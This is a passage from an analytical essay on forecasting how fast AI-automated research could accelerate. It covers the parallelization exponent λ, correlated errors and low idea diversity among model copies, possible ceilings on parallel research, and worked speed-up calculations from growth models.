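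Studies that count people, such as the one by Gote and colleagues, need no salary correction. Bloom and colleagues' data need only a partial correction, because their wage adjustment already removes the general rise in graduate pay, but not any extra rise in researchers' pay.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while the share of the labour force doing research tripled. They infer ability from earnings. People who leave research earn less than those who stay, which suggests that researchers on the margin of choosing another career are less able than average. They also cite evidence from Denmark, where the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially after the government expanded PhD places.

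If the number of researchers triples but their average ability falls to 51% of what it was, their total ability rises only 1.5-fold. A study that counted researchers without adjusting for ability could then report a λ of 0.39, even if equally able researchers had a λ of 1. Dividing the patent studies' average λ of 0.2 by 0.39 would give a λ of about 0.5 for AI copies.

That correction is probably too large. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the decline to the growth of college education. Among graduates, the choice between research and other work slightly raised researchers' average ability, so a field that recruits graduates from other fields might see little decline. The same correction would also raise a λ of 0.56 for software teams to an implausible 1.4, so those teams can't have experienced close to the full decline.

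Ekerdt and Wu also don't estimate λ. They set it to 1 and use the fall in ability to correct the difficulty exponent, β, which drops by 46%. When MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that falling ability explains about half of the stepping-on-toes effect, they therefore seem to apply a correction for β to λ. Lowering β and raising λ both increase r, so a forecaster who does both may count the same decline in ability twice.

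### What copies can share

New copies of a model have identical weights and can start with the same context, meaning the notes, code and results given to the model as input. Trammell points out that they can also share experiment logs and don't need years of education or onboarding. A company can duplicate a copy that has spent a day on a problem, and each duplicate will have everything the original learned. Combining what separate copies have learned is harder, because two copies that have worked separately for a day still have to read each other's notes.

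Instant onboarding may have little effect on λ. If every human recruit spends the first six months of a three-year job learning, the organization loses a sixth of its work whether it employs ten people or 10,000. Removing that loss makes each worker 20% more productive but leaves λ unchanged. Onboarding lowers λ only if newcomers have more to learn in larger organizations, or if a study measures output just after a burst of hiring, as in the late software projects Brooks described.

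Shared logs could make more difference, because human data do include the time lost to repeating other people's failures. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a team of nine AI agents that shared findings while working on a machine learning problem. During development, they gave the agents a keyword search, a more flexible search tool, or a copy of all findings in each agent's workspace. The full copy worked best, because agents came across useful results they wouldn't have known to search for.

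However, sharing doesn't always beat dividing the work in advance. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in open-source software. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents with assigned sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's flaws were outside the assigned sections, and when Anthropic counted only flaws inside those sections, the two methods found a similar number per token.

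Agents can also have access to the same code without working on it together. When Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game, older models left many of their changes out of the shared program, especially in larger groups. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a high proportion of their changes while also collaborating on the same files.

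Another advantage Trammell mentions is that copies presumably won't leave to found rival companies, which some growth models suggest would help innovation a great deal. This doesn't justify a higher λ within one company, though, because estimates from individual teams don't include the effect of departing staff on competition. Across a whole field, the effect could go either way, since people who change jobs create rivals but also spread ideas that other companies might otherwise have to rediscover.

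Together, these advantages probably justify a modest increase in λ. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once, but doesn't estimate its size.

### The effective number of researchers

A thousand copies of one model may be worth far fewer than a thousand independent researchers. Suppose n researchers estimate the same quantity, such as how much a new training method will help. If each estimate has variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average is:

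σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of researchers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.1, a thousand copies count as about 10. Adding more copies can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

This formula fits the parts of research in which copies average their estimates or vote, such as predicting which of two methods will work better in a large model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when copies of one model estimated unfamiliar quantities, their random errors were almost uncorrelated, so averaging could remove them. But the models also had biases on particular questions, and these biases correlated at 0.64 to 0.83 between models, depending on the measure. Averaging about 15 models would have shrunk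 independent biases almost fourfold, but on two of the four sets of questions it did not reduce the bias.

The formula doesn't fit when copies do separate tasks. If a company has 1,000 useful experiments to run and gives one to each copy, it gets 1,000 results no matter how alike the copies think.

Searching for a solution falls between these cases, because only one copy has to succeed. Suppose a copy has an average chance of 10% of solving a problem, but some problems are harder than others for every copy, so copies' successes have a correlation of 0.1. If the chances follow a beta distribution, a standard way to describe variation in probabilities, the share of problems that at least one copy solves is 52% with 10 copies, 90% with 100, and 99% with 1,000. The table gives the number of independent researchers who would do equally well.

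| Copies | Averaging estimates | Searching for one solution | Doing separate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 22 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 41 | 1,000 |

In the search example, λ is about 0.5 between 10 and 100 copies and 0.27 between 100 and 1,000. Each extra copy still helps, but less than the one before. The example also assumes that someone can recognize a correct solution.

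Human researchers aren't independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters, compared with an average of 0.77 between three AI models. At a correlation of 0.2, a group of people of any size is equivalent to at most five independent forecasters, while at 0.77 a group of models is equivalent to at most 1.3. Human estimates of λ already include the effect of people thinking alike, so a forecaster should correct only for the additional similarity between copies.

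### What thirty copies add

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how the effective number changes as a group grows. They gave groups of up to 30 copies of a model multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Hard and GPQA and arithmetic word problems from GSM-Hard. The copies answered separately and then revised their answers twice. In some groups they read one another's answers before revising, which the study calls debate, while in others each copy saw only its own previous answer.

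The study allows the correlation to fall as the group grows:

ρ = c × n^(−γ)

Substituting this into the earlier formula gives a law with two parameters:

effective number = n / (1 + c(n − 1)n^(−γ))

Here c sets the level of correlation and γ (gamma) sets how quickly it falls. (Bertalanič and Fortuna write β for γ, but their β is unrelated to the difficulty exponent.) If γ is zero, the effective number can't exceed 1/c. If γ is between zero and 1, the effective number keeps growing, eventually in proportion to n^γ. If γ is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to n.

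The table shows the results for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The effective number here measures how many distinct answers the group gave.

| Questions | Effective number after debate | Effective number after separate revision |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| GPQA | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.8 | 6.1 |

After debate, γ was close to zero on all three sets. With separate revision, it was about 0.25 on the word problems, so doubling a large group would raise the effective number by about 19%. When Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted the law to groups of two to five copies, its predictions for groups of seven to 30 were off by 5% to 12% on average, depending on the model. A company could therefore use a small pilot to judge whether larger groups would add variety on similar questions.

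Communication makes copies more alike. On the word problems, agreement between copies rose from 0.51 before debate to 0.78 after. On GPQA, all 30 copies gave the same wrong answer to 48% of questions after debate, compared with 35% after separate revision. The groups' overall accuracy was about the same, but a vote can't correct a mistake that every copy makes.

These effective numbers shouldn't replace λ in a forecast. Thirty copies that agree on the right answer count as one, even though nothing has gone wrong. Measuring correctness instead of the number of distinct answers avoids this problem and still gives a ceiling on every set. But part of the correlation in correctness exists because some questions are hard for every copy. The questions also had fixed answers, while a research problem may have many useful ones.

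The study's comparison with people is even less useful for adjusting λ. Fitting the formula to three human studies gives a ρ of 0.02 to 0.35, compared with 0.56 to 0.85 for debating models. But two of the human studies measured how hard people pulled on a rope and how loudly they shouted, where groups fall short because people make less effort or coordinate it badly, not because they have the same ideas.

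More capable models may be more alike. A version of Qwen2.5 with about four times as many parameters had a higher c after debate on all three sets of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

### How similar are models' research ideas?

Anthropic's agents often made the same choices even when they had thousands of alternatives. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch of their code. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program.

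Tests of research ideas show a similar lack of variety. For *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Bisht, Kumar and colleagues asked 12 models for new hypotheses that extended papers in materials science and biology. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which converts the similarity between items into an effective number of distinct ones. Ten hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9 distinct ones in materials science and 2.6 in biology. The test had no human comparison, and ten scientists extending the same paper might also have overlapped a great deal.

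Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared research ideas from models and people in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 published papers, identified earlier work that probably inspired each one, and asked nine models to propose a new idea based on that work. They then sorted the ideas by motivation, such as explaining a puzzling result or fixing a likely failure. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas.

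The human ideas were spread across the seven types of motivation about as widely as if they had been divided equally among 6.1 types. The equivalent figure for the models was 2.9 to 4.4, so the human ideas were 1.4 to 2.1 times as varied. This ratio is the most useful figure for adjusting a human λ, but it doesn't measure duplication, because two ideas of the same type can still be entirely different projects. Chen and colleagues also compared each model with thousands of human authors, and a single research team would probably be less varied.

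Evidence from outside research supports the same conclusion. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas were less varied than human ones in all five datasets it examined, though the models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old.

### Making copies more varied

Using several different models has helped only modestly. When Bisht and colleagues took ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one model, the effective number rose from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that mixing three model families raised the effective number for 30 debating copies by 10% to 26%. The ceilings in their fitted law rose by 45% to 64%, but the measured increases are more reliable.

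Giving agents different directions has produced a larger gain, though the evidence comes from a single comparison. The agents in the study by Wen and colleagues looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. Their score was the share of the gap between the weak model and a fully trained strong one that they closed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that human researchers scored 0.23 after a week, while nine agents with different starting directions reached 0.97. A team without assigned directions quickly settled on similar ideas and scored just under 0.69.

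The directions worked best when they were vague, such as a suggestion to try reweighting the data. Wen and colleagues also asked Claude to write a long list of specific ideas in advance, but the ideas clustered around a few approaches and the agents made much less progress. In later work on correcting flaws in models' behaviour, Anthropic found that starting from human researchers' ideas didn't improve results. Nine broad directions are easy to think of, but a company with 100,000 copies would need far more, and a list written by a model might be repetitive.

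Other ways of prompting have less evidence behind them. *Structure Liberates* (2026) reports that a structured method of developing ideas from a fixed set of papers produces more varied research plans. But more varied plans don't necessarily speed up progress, since some of the added variety may be bad ideas.

Fine-tuning, or further training, might address one cause of the problem. Bisht and colleagues cite evidence that training models on human preferences makes their answers less varied because it rewards familiar responses. They recommend training methods that preserve a wider range of answers. Trammell expects that fine-tuning could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

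### A worked adjustment

The table starts with the λ of 0.49 to 0.64 that fits Gote and colleagues' results for software teams, then shows low, central and high values after each adjustment.

| Step | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ for human software teams | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.64 | Data |
| Salaries: no change, because the study counted people | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.64 | Data |
| Falling ability: divide by 1, 0.9 or 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.80 | Judgment, though data show that ability can fall |
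| Shared context and logs: add 0, 0.05 or 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.90 | Judgment |
| Less varied ideas: divide the number of projects by 2.1, 1.7 or 1.4 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.86 | Data on types of idea; judgment that projects follow the same pattern |
| Several different models: multiply the number of projects by 1.1, 1.2 or 1.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.89 | Data on answers and hypotheses; judgment that projects follow the same pattern |

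The last two steps use the earlier model in which researchers choose projects at random. In that model, a λ of 0.67 corresponds to about 0.75 researchers per project. If copies think of 1.7 times fewer projects than people would, there are 1.28 copies per project, and λ falls to 0.49. Using several AI models increases the number of projects by a fifth, which raises λ to 0.56.

The adjustments happen to cancel out, so the central value doesn't change. The low and high columns apply only if every uncertain choice is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely, so 0.3 to 0.8 is a more reasonable range. That is still much wider than the range for human teams, mainly because nobody knows how often copies would duplicate one another's projects.

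The table leaves out assigned directions because one comparison between two teams of nine isn't enough to tell how λ would change. If assigned directions work as well in larger groups, λ could be in the upper half of the range. But the table is for a modest increase in researchers, and λ would be lower with 30 times as many copies choosing from the same list of projects.

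## Deciding whether parallel research has a ceiling

When λ is below 1, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but still adds something. If λ is 0.6, a field can make progress 1,000 times as fast by employing 100,000 times as many researchers, and a million times as fast by employing 10 billion times as many. Trammell argues that this can't be right, because today's tools put a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once, and researchers beyond that ceiling add nothing.

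### The robot factory

Trammell imagines a robot factory where engineers are trying to produce robots faster or more cheaply. The factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the team, because they have to think of improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds.

The idea production function, by contrast, implies no ceiling. Suppose 100 engineers can double the factory's productivity in a year, and λ is 0.6. A year contains about 52,600 ten-minute periods, so doubling productivity in ten minutes would take 52,600^(1/0.6), or about 74 million, times as many engineers. That is 7.4 billion people, most of the world's population, and the equation implies that they would succeed. With a lower λ, the factory would need more engineers, but some number would always be enough.

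The ceiling may not be a physical limit. Engineers who already had much better tools, including better robots, might be able to redesign and rebuild the factory quickly, but developing those tools also takes time.

### A ceiling that research can raise

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell adds parallelization technology as an input to the usual growth model. The term covers whatever lets people divide research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. Effective research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

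If P is the largest number of researchers that a field can use at once, a simple way to add this rule to the idea production function is:

growth rate of A = constant × min(S, P)^λ × A^(−β)

If P is 10,000 and the field has 2,000 researchers, hiring more speeds up progress as usual, and raising P has no immediate effect. If the field has 50,000 researchers, 40,000 of them add nothing, and only better tools or organization would help.

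A ceiling far above the current number of researchers can still matter if that number grows quickly. Suppose a field could use 100 times as many researchers as it has. If the number of researchers doubles each period while usable capacity grows by 50%, the field reaches its ceiling after about 16 periods.

| Period | Researchers (start = 1) | Usable capacity | Share of researchers the field can use |
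|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 8 | 256 | 2,563 | 100% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 65,684 | 100% |
| 20 | About 1.05 million | About 333,000 | 32% |
| 24 | About 16.8 million | About 1.68 million | 10% |

The ceiling starts to bind after 16 periods. With λ at 0.6, labour's contribution to progress grows by 52% per period before then and by 28% afterwards. A forecaster with data from only the first 16 periods would see no sign of the slowdown.

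If many AI copies arrived suddenly, the ceiling would take effect much sooner. If the number of researchers jumped 30-fold at the start and then doubled each period, the ceiling would take effect after about four periods. If it jumped more than 100-fold, the ceiling would take effect immediately.

Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of research inputs was the bigger constraint. If so, we can learn little from historical growth data about where the ceiling is.

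### Explosion, slower explosion or steady growth

Once AI does all the research, better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so S rises with A. Trammell describes three possible outcomes:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual result holds, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
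- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it accelerate indefinitely.

The simple equation above can show where the boundaries might fall. Suppose that each time software quality doubles, S doubles once and P doubles θ (theta) times. With experiment compute fixed and the ceiling binding, the growth rate is proportional to A^(θp − β), so progress accelerates only if θ is greater than β/p, which equals 1/r. The table uses Forethought's median values (p = 0.3, β = 0.25 and r = 1.2) and starts when the ceiling begins to bind.

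| Doublings of usable capacity per doubling of software quality, θ | Change in software's doubling time over the next ten doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 29% shorter | Usual acceleration |
| 0.9 | 13% shorter | Slower acceleration |
| 0.83 | None | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | Progress slows |
| 0 | 5.7 times as long | Progress slows sharply |

If r is 1.2, a slower explosion requires θ to be between 0.83 and 1, which is a narrow range. A higher r widens the range. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, and at 1.9 the range would be 0.53 to 1.

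They calculate that returns this high would make AI progress ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation, if r didn't fall and research hit no other bottleneck. Research would hit such a bottleneck if parallelization technology lagged behind the number of AI researchers.

Estimates of r are still useful if research has a ceiling, because an r below 1 rules out an explosion from better software alone in Trammell's model as well as in the usual one. But an r above 1 no longer guarantees acceleration, because θ could be too low. Nobody has measured θ, and Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied the question.

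### The jump from human to machine coordination

Replacing human researchers with AI copies could greatly raise the ceiling, because copies can share context and experiment logs. In Trammell's model, this would be a large one-time jump in P.

In the example with 100 times spare capacity, a tenfold jump in P would delay the ceiling from period 16 to period 24, and another tenfold jump would delay it by eight more periods. Neither jump would change how fast P grows afterwards, so if the number of researchers keeps growing faster than P, it will eventually catch up.

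A large improvement in coordination also doesn't speed up experiments that have to run in sequence. Suppose better coordination lets a company manage 1,000 times as many researchers on a project, but the project's longest chain of steps limits the gain in speed to a factor of 50. The company will reach that limit long before it has more researchers than it can coordinate. One reader of Trammell's paper suggested that AI systems might eventually share their internal states directly instead of writing notes, which would nearly eliminate the coordination problem. The length of the longest chain would then matter more.

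### Can faster or smarter copies get around the ceiling?

A company at the ceiling could use its computing power to run fewer, faster copies of its AI, which are worth more when the parallelization penalty is severe. Davidson used this point to defend his 2023 model, arguing that a larger penalty could increase the boost from AI.

The argument is even stronger with a ceiling. If a field can use only 10,000 researchers at once, another million copies add nothing, but making the existing 10,000 think twice as fast still doubles labour's contribution. Once a field reaches its ceiling, a forecaster can't follow Forethought in converting a gain in speed into an equivalent number of copies, because no number of extra copies would have the same effect. The same is true of gains in ability, and Trammell himself lists smarter AI systems as a separate way for automation to speed up research.

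But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that faster thinking also has limits. AI takes time to go once around the loop of improving AI and putting the improvement to use, and Ord calls this the generation time. The usual equations treat the process as continuous, but some loops take months because they include training a new model.

Suppose each loop doubles software quality, the first takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the last. An unlimited number of loops would then fit into two years, and software quality would rise without limit. If no loop can take less than a month, however, software quality will eventually double every month. That is a 4,096-fold improvement each year, but the growth is still exponential. Ord proves more generally that if the time per loop can't fall towards zero, software quality can't become infinite in a finite time,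 however much each loop achieves.

A ceiling on parallel work therefore limits how much each loop can achieve, while a minimum generation time limits how many loops fit into a year. If both apply, adding copies won't remove either limit. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. He expects AI progress to speed up until it reaches a much faster exponential rate, then slow down as AI approaches some upper limit.

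Davidson has also criticized Trammell's model. One reader who recommended the paper thought his criticism was right when the model is used to predict when AI will automate research, but not when it is used to predict what happens next. The distinction makes sense because the research workforce is likely to grow more gradually before full automation, which gives tools more time to keep up.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. Trammell is less sceptical. He expects automation to greatly accelerate innovation in many fields, and claims only that a ceiling could delay or prevent *endless* acceleration. The ceiling applies to invention, not production, so a robot industry could keep expanding by building more factories even if it had stopped finding better designs.

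### An exponent that falls gradually

A field may have no single point at which extra researchers become useless. If people start with the work that is easiest to divide, the tasks left for later recruits will be harder to divide, and λ will fall gradually. The logarithmic returns that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* follow this pattern.

Logarithmic returns never reach a ceiling, but they can end acceleration sooner than a distant ceiling would. Suppose p is 0.3 when AI takes over research and falls along a logarithmic curve as the number of AI researchers grows. After an n-fold increase, it will be:

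p = 0.3 / (1 + 0.3 × ln n)

Progress accelerates only while p is greater than β. If β is 0.25 and r is 1.2, acceleration would end after the number of researchers had roughly doubled. With r at 1.9, it would last until the number had risen 20-fold.

An initial surge of copies would use up much of this room. If a company suddenly had 30 times as many researchers, progress would become twice as fast, but p would fall to 0.15, which is below β, so progress would start to slow as soon as the surge ended. With a constant p of 0.3, the same surge would make progress 2.8 times as fast and leave it accelerating.

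If ideas didn't get harder to find, β would be zero and logarithmic returns would produce endless acceleration. Even then, as Ord shows for an equation of this form, software quality would never become infinite in a finite time. He points out that the power law in the standard equation is a convenient choice, and that equations of a different form can give faster-than-exponential growth without ever reaching infinity.

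### Telling a ceiling from a low exponent

A low exponent and a nearby ceiling can look the same in a small set of data. Suppose λ is 0.6 for small teams and falls smoothly as the number of researchers approaches and then passes P:

effective researchers = S × P / (S + P)

The local λ is 0.55 when S is a tenth of P, 0.30 when they are equal and 0.05 when S is ten times P. Someone who measured it only where S is close to P would get about 0.3 and might conclude that research has a severe but constant penalty. They would then predict that 100 times as many researchers would multiply labour's contribution by 4, when the true figure in this example is 1.5.

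Trammell suggests using AI agents to measure λ at widely different team sizes. If doubling a group of 500 agents still clearly helps, any ceiling for that kind of work is above 500. But no experiment can rule out a ceiling above the largest group it tested, and a constant λ that fits all the existing data is no evidence against one. Ord similarly concludes that the returns to research over a finite range can't show whether there will eventually be an intelligence explosion.

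Experimenters can also change the agents' speed. Faster agents help whether parallel research has a low exponent or has hit a ceiling, but extra agents help only if it hasn't hit a ceiling.

Another test is to improve coordination tools and see which groups benefit. If a tool helps groups of four and 400 by the same proportion, it has made everyone more productive without changing λ or the ceiling. If it helps only the group of 400, it has probably raised the ceiling.

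*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) gives a small example of how much organization can matter. Three AI workers tried to improve a version of libexpat, a software library for reading XML files. Another agent, the Advisor, normally gave each worker a different task, but in some runs the experimenters withheld its instructions. In one round of such a run, all three workers independently added the same feature, and none improved the score. Later in that run, two workers submitted code identical except for one label.

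For those tasks, three workers achieved no more than one would have. The Advisor had proposed three different tasks, so the limit came from the missing instructions. The same kind of overlap occurred in all three runs without instructions. However, three workers are too few to show where the ceiling would be for a well-organized team.

Some apparent ceilings will disappear as AI improves. Tadepalli models research in which AI can do only some of the tasks and humans have to do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed:

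human researchers / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here a is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ (sigma), which is below 1, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. When σ is 0.5, the limit is four times the human workforce if AI can do half the tasks, 100 times if it can do 90%, and 10,000 times if it can do 99%.

Full automation removes this limit but not Trammell's ceiling. If AI companies find today that extra agents have stopped helping, they should check whether the agents are waiting for people to review their work or make decisions. If they are, the result is weak evidence of how many agents could work together without people.

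### When the choice matters

Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands, so this would be roughly a 1,000-fold increase. Even if efficiency kept improving at the current rate, the workforce could grow another 100-fold over months or years, for a total increase of 100,000-fold.

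The table shows how much faster progress would be if the whole increase came from extra copies working at human speed. Experiment compute and the ceiling stay fixed, and p starts at 0.3.

| Assumption | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant exponent, no ceiling | 2.0 times as fast | 7.9 | 31.6 |
| Ceiling at 1,000 times today's number | 2.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
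| Ceiling at 100 times | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ceiling at 10 times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logarithmic returns | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

For a tenfold increase, the value of p usually matters more than the shape of the curve. Forethought's range for p, from 0.15 to 0.6, gives speed-ups of 1.4 to 4.0. A ceiling would matter more only if the field were already close to it. For a thousandfold increase, the shape can change the estimated speed-up by a factor of four, and for a 100,000-fold increase by a factor of 16.

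These figures probably overstate the effect of a ceiling, because some of the workforce that Chan and colleagues describe would come from faster or more capable copies. A workforce equivalent to five million people could be 100,000 copies that each do the work of 50. That is only about 20 to 100 times the size of a company with 1,000 to 5,000 employees, so a ceiling at 100 times today's number might not limit research at first. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how many copies will run at once, and how fast, before deciding whether a ceiling applies.

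## Calculating the gain from many fast copies

Once a forecaster has settled on a number of copies, their speed, and values for λ and the labour share, the initial gain takes one line of arithmetic. With experiment compute fixed:

initial speed-up = (increase in copies)^(λα) × (increase in speed)^α

Davidson and Houlden, who wrote Forethought's study, use 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α. Having 30 times as many researchers then makes software progress 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast. Having every researcher think 30 times as fast multiplies it by a further 30^0.5 = 5.5, which gives a total of about 15. (The study prints the first exponent as α to the power λ, which would give 9.4 instead of 2.8. The stated result matches λ times α.)

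### Which inputs matter most

The parallel exponent affects only the contribution from extra copies, so even a large change in λ has a moderate effect on the total.

| λ | Gain from 30 times as many copies | Total, with each copy 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 15.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.9 | 21.3 |
| 1.0 | 5.5 | 30.0 |

Going from a very severe penalty to none makes the total about four times as large. The labour share, α, matters more because it applies to speed as well as copies. With λ at 0.6, raising α from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the total from 5 to 45. With α at one-third, the share that Epoch AI researchers estimated from OpenAI's spending, the total is 6. Estimating α carefully, instead of setting it to 0.5 by default, is therefore more important than refining λ.

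The mix of copies and speed matters about as much as λ. In every row below, labour is 900 times greater, λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5.

| Increase in copies | Increase in speed | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 900 times | None | 7.7 times |
| 90 times | 10 times | 12.2 times |
| 30 times | 30 times | 15.2 times |
| 10 times | 90 times | 18.9 times |
| None | 900 times | 30.0 times |

The last row assumes that faster thinking keeps its full value at 900 times human speed, which is doubtful. A researcher that fast would finish a working day's thinking in about half a minute and then wait hours for an experiment to finish.

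### What λ does after the first jump

Davidson and Houlden's simulation draws the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, rather than using the figure of 15. They chose this range after comparing several methods. The interviews with AI researchers implied 10 or 28, depending on the question. The *AI 2027* forecasters' analysis gave 5 for an AI that matches the best human coders and 417 for one that matches the best researchers. Davidson and Houlden chose a low median partly because weaker AI systems will have found some of the easy improvements before full automation.

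With a labour share of 0.5, the simple formula would need a λ of only 0.22 to produce a speed-up of 8. The median was chosen for a reason that has little to do with parallel work, so it isn't evidence for a severe penalty. Anyone using the study's online calculator to model a larger penalty has to lower both p and the initial speed-up, because lowering p alone changes only what happens after the first jump.

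What happens afterwards depends on a feedback loop in which better software lets the company run more AI researchers. In this part of the study, λ applies to all research input, not just copies, but the study avoids penalizing speed by converting faster thinking into an equivalent number of copies.

If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(p − β). Each doubling of software therefore multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β − p). Since β equals p/r, this factor is:

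change in doubling time = 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last, with p determining how much less. The table uses an r of 2.5, which is close to the study's median for cases where progress accelerates. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so with an initial speed-up of 8 the first doubling takes about 11 days.

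| p | Change in doubling time after each doubling | Doublings needed for the pace to double | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6% shorter | 11 | 88 days |
| 0.3 | 12% shorter | 5.6 | 69 days |
| 0.6 | 22% shorter | 2.8 | 47 days |

Without any acceleration, ten doublings would take 114 days. Quadrupling p cuts the time by a little less than half, whereas quadrupling the initial speed-up would cut it to a quarter. A higher p can also slow progress. If r is 0.6, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last when p is 0.15 and 32% longer when p is 0.6, because p determines how quickly the pace changes, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

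The table keeps r constant, but in the simulation r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, which the study estimates are 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. The simulation gives a 57% chance that software improvements alone will fit at least three years of AI progress into one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten years.

Simple arithmetic shows how much these two results depend on λ. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of all AI progress, so three years of AI progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as usual. With a labour share of 0.5, the 30 fast copies per researcher achieve that without any later acceleration, even if λ is only 0.1. Ten years of progress in one requires software to improve 20 times as fast, which without acceleration requires a λ of at least 0.76. The three-year result therefore depends mostly on the labour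 share and on how fast the copies think, while the ten-year result also requires a small parallelization penalty, strong feedback, or some of both.

Davidson and Houlden also tested a version in which companies have to retrain their models. Whenever progress becomes twice as fast in this version, training runs must take half as long, so the company uses one extra doubling of software on faster training. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. This version still assumes that a company can keep shortening its training runs, so the result is weak evidence about a long chain of steps that nobody knows how to speed up.

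Tadepalli's simulations also suggest that the biggest uncertainty is how fast AI software is becoming more efficient, not λ. A software-driven intelligence explosion, meaning acceleration that sustains itself without more chips or people, occurs in 49% of the simulations. Learning the rate of efficiency improvement would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. A better estimate of λ would mostly improve forecasts of the speed of the first jump and the later acceleration, not of whether progress accelerates.

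### A limit set by experiment compute

In Forethought's equation, more labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. A company with a billion times as much labour and no extra chips would still gain a lot from another tenfold increase in labour. This may not be true of real experiments, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. The limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and they might learn to do so more reliably.

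The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, called the AI Futures Model, makes labour and compute harder to substitute for each other. It first adds up the coding labour of humans and AI agents and raises the total to a parallel exponent of about 0.5. It also raises experiment compute to the power 0.65, so ten times as many chips count as only 4.5 times as much compute. It then combines the two into what it calls experiment throughput:

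throughput = (w × compute^ρ + (1 − w) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs are measured relative to their starting values, after the exponents have been applied. The weight w sets how important compute is, and the substitution parameter ρ (rho) defaults to −0.155. Setting ρ to zero gives Forethought's equation. A negative ρ means each input becomes less useful as it outgrows the other.

Because ρ is negative, labour^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without end, and throughput approaches a limit of w^(1/ρ). With an illustrative w of 0.5, unlimited labour can raise throughput by a factor of at most 0.5^(−1/0.155), or about 87.

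| Increase in coding labour | Labour after applying an exponent of 0.5 | Gain in throughput if ρ is −0.155 | Gain if ρ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 5.5 times | 2.2 times | 2.3 times |
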